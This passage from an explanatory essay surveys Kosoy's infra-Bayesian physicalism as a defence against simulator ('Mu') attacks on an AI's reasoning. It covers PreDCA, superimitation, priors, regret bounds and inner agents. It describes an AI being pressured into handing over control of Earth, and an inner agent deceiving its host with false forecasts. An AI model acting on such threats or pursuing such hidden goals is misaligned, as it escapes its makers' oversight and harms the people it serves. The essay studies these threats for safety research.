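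Soto then asked whether Mu could also push the person outside the threshold. Kosoy said no, because the simulation has to match reality or the evidence will refute it. Mu has to compute how the AI responds to the user and how the user responds to the AI, so it can't loosen the connection between them. Soto objected that the AI doesn't know every physical detail, especially inside the user's brain, and that Mu could introduce tiny delays there. Kosoy replied that a user who responds slightly later is still within the threshold.

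She was more concerned about a copy of the user too rough to register as an agent. Mu might then be the only agent within the threshold, so the rule against multiple users wouldn't exclude it. This is one reason she considered accepting coarse copies as possible users. If the AI counted the rough copy as a user, it would again find two users and discard the hypothesis.

Soto also doubted that any human-made procedure could remove every attack from so large a space of hypotheses. Kosoy replied that some cryptographic protocols resist every attack in a vast space, as long as certain assumptions hold. In another exchange, a commenter suggested that a hostile optimiser might arise in the machinery that updates the AI's hypotheses, where no filter on hypotheses would find it. Kosoy replied that she intends to use a learning algorithm proved, or at least conjectured, to converge to the correct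 hypothesis. Requiring such an algorithm rules out many practical AI designs, and it depends on a learning theory that physicalism doesn't yet have.

### Physicalist Superimitation

By 2023, Kosoy had developed PreDCA into Physicalist Superimitation, which she later renamed Computational Superimitation. A superimitator works out another agent's goals from that agent's policy and pursues them more effectively than the agent could. In the simplest version, the AI finds all the agents in each hypothesis and looks for the user among them. It discards any hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one user, and infers the user's utility function in each of the rest. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across its prior, using the utility function it inferred for each hypothesis.

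This version doesn't discard a universe just because it contains simulators. A malign hypothesis survives if its simulators stay outside the threshold and it contains exactly one proper user. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* relies on the agreement conjecture to protect against such hypotheses.

Suppose Mu simulates the user in full, keeps its distance, and gives the simulated user a good life only if the AI hands over control. The AI correctly identifies the user in both universes and should infer the same goals in both, since the user's program is the same. If the two universes are equally likely and the losses are those from the earlier example, the AI hands over control, and a physicalist user with the same prior would approve. PreDCA's classifier would discard the simulation hypothesis if it classified Mu as malign.

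Kosoy suggests extending the protocol so that the possible users in different hypotheses can bargain with each other, partly to make acausal trade possible. If they failed to agree, the agent would fall back on the policy from the protocol's simplest version. This kind of bargaining leaves no user worse off than under the fallback, as judged by that user's own beliefs and goals. In this example, though, the fallback already includes handing over control of Earth.

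## Which prior does the argument assume, and could an ordinary learner reach it?

Simulators lose their advantage over a physicalist agent only if the agent has a suitable simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel recommended such a prior in 2021 but left its construction to future research, listing it among the tasks they considered more or less formalised already.

### What a definition has to fix

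Assigning a description length to a physicalist hypothesis requires choosing a language and a way to describe Φ, the hypothesis's set of possible physical states.

If a description had to list every member of Φ, any universe with many particles would need a very long description, and the prior would give more weight to tiny universes and coarse descriptions. It seems more sensible to count the length of a program that generates the states.

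The language must also be able to express Knightian uncertainty, so vague hypotheses can have short descriptions. "Anything may happen" takes only a few bits, so it would have a large weight. This does no harm, because its worst case is equally bad whatever the agent does. A vague hypothesis about simulators could be more dangerous. It might leave the laws of their universe open and specify only that the agent is rewarded if it obeys, which would save most of the 1,000 bits used for Mu's laws in the running example. But it would have to mention the agent, so it would need the agent's source code, G, which would make it longer unless the language happens to have a short name for G.

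The choice of language also matters more to a physicalist agent than to a Cartesian one. Suppose Mu's universe is a grid of cells, and its laws and ours both take 1,000 bits in one language. In another language, which has grids built in, Mu's laws take only 940. This would hardly affect Kappa, since the malign hypothesis was already 400 bits ahead. For a physicalist agent, those 60 bits turn even odds into 2^60 to 1 in Mu's favour. Christiano thought a consensus rule could tolerate only roughly 30 bits.

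### A prior without physical states

A physicalist agent's loss depends only on computations, so the agent does not need the physical states after it applies the bridge transform. A reader of the 2021 article therefore asked why the theory includes physical states at all.

Kosoy answered that the right prior is arguably the one we get by taking a simplicity prior over theories of physics and applying the bridge transform to each theory. On reflection, she thought a simplicity prior directly over beliefs about computational facts might be about the same, if it allowed only beliefs that the bridge transform leaves unchanged. The theory could then do without Φ, but it would still need the transform. She added that finding the best prior for a general intelligence is a big open problem, and that defining it might require Φ after all.

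Ogren develops this idea in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which defines hypotheses directly over computational facts. Under these hypotheses, an agent can't be certain that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the universe depends on the answer. If physics leaves several answers open, the hypothesis must allow each of them to be correct. Ogren proves that every such hypothesis can be derived from some description of physics by the conservative bridge transform, so dropping Φ doesn't exclude any.

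This prior could still change the hypotheses' weights. A short theory of physics gives a short hypothesis about computations, because the hypothesis only adds a fixed instruction to apply the transform. But some collections of computational facts might have short descriptions that don't involve physics. Designers who adopted this prior would have to check whether any of these descriptions favour simulators.

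In later notes, Kosoy sketched a possible version of Solomonoff's prior for physicalists. Each hypothesis is a program, M, that can consult two oracles. One oracle gives the output of any program in the computational universe y, which we suppose is the correct one, and the other does the same for an alternative, y′. M has to decide whether physics leaves y′ open. It can use random bits, which represent ordinary chance, and "ambiguous" bits, which represent Knightian uncertainty. It may rule out y′ only if the two oracles gave different answers to at least one of its queries.

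In the lamp example, M could query both oracles for the output of the program that controls the lamp, and rule out y′ if their answers differ. Physics then fixes that output, so the universe runs the program. For the universe to run an AI, M must query the oracles about the AI's code. M can contain the code or compute it, for instance by simulating a planet on which somebody writes it.

With this prior, comparing Earth and Mu means comparing the length of the shortest M that arrives at the AI's code and history through people on Earth with the length of the shortest M that does so through simulators. This is a definite mathematical question, but Kosoy doesn't answer it in the sketch, and the answer would be very hard to compute.

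### What has been proved about learning

A learner's regret is how much more it loses than it would have if it had known the truth from the start. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on regret. Kosoy and Appel proved many properties of the bridge transform in 2021 but no regret bounds.

They did expect physicalist agents to learn faster, because the agents' hypotheses are shorter. This argument draws on results about ordinary learners. In Thompson sampling, a learner repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts as if it were true. When the learner is choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, a well-known theorem guarantees a given regret bound after a time that grows with the square of the prior's entropy, which measures the learner's initial uncertainty in bits. If removing the bridge rule reduced the entropy from 1,500 bits to 1,000, that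 time would fall by more than half. In other tasks, the time can grow exponentially. An agent that has to guess an n-digit password, and learns only whether each guess is right, needs at least on the order of 2^n attempts.

Kosoy described to Filan what a simple bound for physicalist agents might look like. If an experiment would tell the agent which universe it is in, and the agent loses almost nothing by running it, the agent should do about as well as if it had known the answer from the start. A similar bound should hold for an agent that can easily run a program whose output it needs to know. She and Appel had not proved either bound. Even if they had, the first wouldn't apply to a faithful simulation, because every experiment there gives the same result as on Earth until Mu chooses to change the results.

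Kosoy later proposed a definition of learning for physicalist agents that doesn't require them to find out which universe they are in. She thinks no agent can be sure of finding that out safely, since the universe may contain traps (mistakes that can't be undone). But an agent can learn about mathematics if it has enough computing power and we ignore the side effects of its calculations.

Her proposed agent has three parts. During training, a Learner runs thought experiments on a Simulator, a general-purpose computer. The Learner then writes a program for a Controller, which handles all contact with the outside world. The agent counts as learning if its average loss, as expected under its prior about physics, approaches that of the best available policy as the training time grows.

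This is a standard for algorithms, and showing that some algorithm meets it would require a separate proof. Meeting it also wouldn't protect an agent with a bad prior. If the prior about physics favoured simulators, an agent that met the standard would only become better at working out what the simulators want.

Kosoy spent most of 2022 on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents in slot-machine problems and made little progress on physicalism. In April 2025, Ogren's list of future work still included defining a kind of regret that a physicalist agent can keep low and proving bounds on it.

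*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) presents a first proof of concept of an infra-Bayesian agent, for simple problems in which the agent faces the same kind of choice in every round. The agent stores a finite set of probability distributions over what it may observe. With each distribution, it stores a number that records the value of possibilities its observations have ruled out, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan. It then picks the policy with the best worst case.

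In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, this infra-Bayesian agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners. It also did better on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. The agent took only the closed box, the choice that pays best.

These results support planning for the worst case when a predictor responds to the agent's policy, as simulators would. But Aryal and colleagues tested a Cartesian agent, which has hypotheses about its own observations and doesn't look for its own program in a universe.

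### Wouldn't a universal learner discover physicalism?

If physicalism is a good way to reason, we might expect a Cartesian agent with a broad enough prior to discover it. One can rewrite a selfish physicalist agent's beliefs as an unusual Cartesian prior, which predicts the agent's observations as any Cartesian prior does. Solomonoff's prior, which AIXI uses, gives some weight to every computable prior, including this one. AIXI should therefore eventually predict about as well as a physicalist, by the theorem on total error that Sterkenburg states.

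Kosoy and Appel reply that this weight is tiny. The rewritten prior predicts observations by locating where the universe runs the agent's source code, so its description has to include that code. If some universes run several copies of the agent, the description also has to include the agent's loss function. AIXI is uncomputable, so its source code would be infinitely long and the hypothesis would have zero weight.

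A computable agent has a finite program, but it needs a long one to score high on Kosoy and Appel's scale, which compares agents with random policies. If those policies are drawn from a simplicity prior, a random policy has a probability of at least about 2^(−K) of doing as well as an agent whose shortest program has K bits, because it may be the agent's own policy. The agent's score therefore can't be much higher than K. An agent with a score of a million needs a program of about a million bits or more, so it gives physicalism a starting weight of at most about 2^(−1,000,000).

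The effect on simulators is easier to see if we treat "find where the universe runs G and read its inputs" as another kind of bridge rule. The table uses the running example's numbers and ignores the few bits needed to state the search.

| Link between physics and observations | True hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bridge rule or output channel | 1,500 bits | 1,100 bits |
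| Search for G, with a million bits of code | 1,001,000 bits | 1,001,000 bits |
| Search for G, with a 50-bit name for the code | 1,050 bits | 1,050 bits |

An agent with a million bits of code gains nothing from the search, because the ordinary versions of both hypotheses are far shorter. Mu keeps its 400-bit lead, and more data won't reduce it while the simulation remains faithful. The theorem about total error still holds, but it allows the agent up to a million bits more error than a physicalist, and one well-timed mistake is enough for the attack to succeed.

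The last row shows a way around the problem that Kosoy described to Filan. If the agent has a computer that can run a short version of the agent's own program, its hypotheses can refer to the program as something the computer runs, without spelling it out in full. Her toy example is AIXI with a computer that contains a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. AIXI is a short program on such a computer, so it can state physicalist hypotheses briefly.

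With a 50-bit name, the true and malign hypotheses are equally long, just as they are for an agent that starts out as a physicalist. A longer name would help less. With a 300-bit name, the true hypothesis would need 1,300 bits, while the malign one could keep using its old output channel and need only 1,100.

Nobody can build a halting oracle, so it is unclear how much this helps real AIs. The original reply is also less certain for them. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that when computing power is limited, an intelligent agent's program doesn't have to be long, because a short learning algorithm could become very capable with enough data and computing time. They suggest that such an agent might face a similar penalty, because translating physicalist hypotheses into Cartesian ones could require an enormous number of environment states, but they leave the analysis to later work.

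Stating a Cartesian hypothesis in physicalist terms also requires the source code, because one has to specify that the actions in the hypothesis come from G. An intelligent physicalist agent therefore gives little weight to worlds built around its own inputs and outputs.

As a possible compromise, Kosoy and Appel mention measuring description length relative to the agent's own source code, so that referring to the code doesn't add to a hypothesis's length. This would put Cartesian and physicalist hypotheses on a roughly equal footing for selfish agents, and might help designers get Cartesian algorithms to do physicalist reasoning.

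But the compromise would weaken the protection against hypotheses that give the agent special treatment. An exception to the laws of physics that applies only when G sees black pixels would again take only a few bits to specify. A malign hypothesis could also connect G directly to the electron spins in Mu's universe, using a 100-bit address. This hypothesis would take 1,100 bits in total, so it would still be less likely than the true one, which takes 1,000. However, Mu would no longer have to run the agent's program, so more universes could attempt the attack.

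Kosoy told Filan that even if some Cartesian agents can discover physicalism for themselves, starting out as a physicalist would still have advantages. She also said researchers would need the theory to understand which hypotheses a Cartesian agent ends up with.

### An agent inside the hypothesis

The reader who had trouble believing the Holy One's reasoning also asked Kosoy why, if she could invent a theory that resists acausal attacks, a clever AI couldn't invent one too or just read her article.

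Kosoy answered that a Cartesian agent can probably learn to be a physicalist, though she warned that she might be confused. One of the agent's hypotheses could itself be a physicalist agent that tries to be as successful a hypothesis as possible. This inner agent would reason about the universe as a whole, locate its host in it and predict what the host will see. It would have to be computationally simpler than its host, so this way of thinking would be less efficient than reasoning as a physicalist from the start.

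She speculated that people do something similar when they think about the laws of physics, and use more direct methods for everything else. The difficulty of the indirect approach might help explain why humanity took so long to develop science and was so reluctant to give up the belief that it was at the centre of the universe.

An AI that learned physicalism in this way might escape the simulators but come under the influence of the inner agent, whose goal is to succeed as a hypothesis, which isn't what the AI's makers want. The agreement conjecture might not help, because it may require similar goals, and the inner agents of two different hosts would have different goals. Kosoy thought the result could be severe misalignment, though she had not worked out any detailed examples.

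The inner agent might steer its host towards situations that it predicts better than its rivals do. It might forecast disaster for every action except the one that leads to such a situation. As with Mu's empty threats, the host would never find out that the forecasts of disaster were false.

### Can programmers choose an AI's hypotheses?

The same reader doubted that programmers will be able to decide in such detail how an AI thinks. Human genes don't seem to specify one kind of bridge rule over another. If people have bridge rules at all, those rules develop through a complicated interaction between learning algorithms, experience and feedback. An AI might likewise form its picture of the world through a long search that nobody directs step by step.

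Kosoy replied that programmers write specific code, which works well for some hypotheses and badly for others, so they do control which hypotheses the AI can learn. She also said she wasn't ruling out AIs that search for better ways of thinking. She had designed her framework for agents with their own computers partly to model self-improvement, and physicalism is a special case of that framework.

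Her reply shows that programmers influence the hypotheses, but they also need to know what effect their choices have. People who train a neural network choose its structure and data, which influences which patterns are simple for it, but they can't tell from those choices how many bits it would need to represent its own place in the universe. To rely on Kosoy's argument, they would need a learning algorithm whose prior they understand, and physicalism doesn't yet have one.

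The reader suggested training the AI's motivations instead. The AI could learn to dislike revising its whole picture of the world in response to arguments about which observer it is. If a plan seemed attractive in one way and terrible in another, it would stop and ask for guidance. This might be enough for an AI that only has to help people build a safer successor.

Kosoy thought this kind of training was conceivable but not easy. She also pointed out that stopping for conflicts has the same problem as a consensus rule, because a Cartesian AI that is almost certain it lives in a simulation gives too little weight to objections based on the true hypothesis.

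Programmers would need less control if advanced AIs tended to become physicalists anyway. In 2022, Kosoy's best guess was that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually become physicalist. Ogren speculates that language models and other AI systems may come to behave like physicalist agents. The evidence is that a theory designed to stop agents from giving themselves special importance also helps with several other problems, such as how an agent can care about things it doesn't observe. This is a reason to take the theory seriously, but it is weak evidence about what training will produce, because training rewards accurate predictions and a Cartesian hypothesis that copies reality faithfully also makes them.
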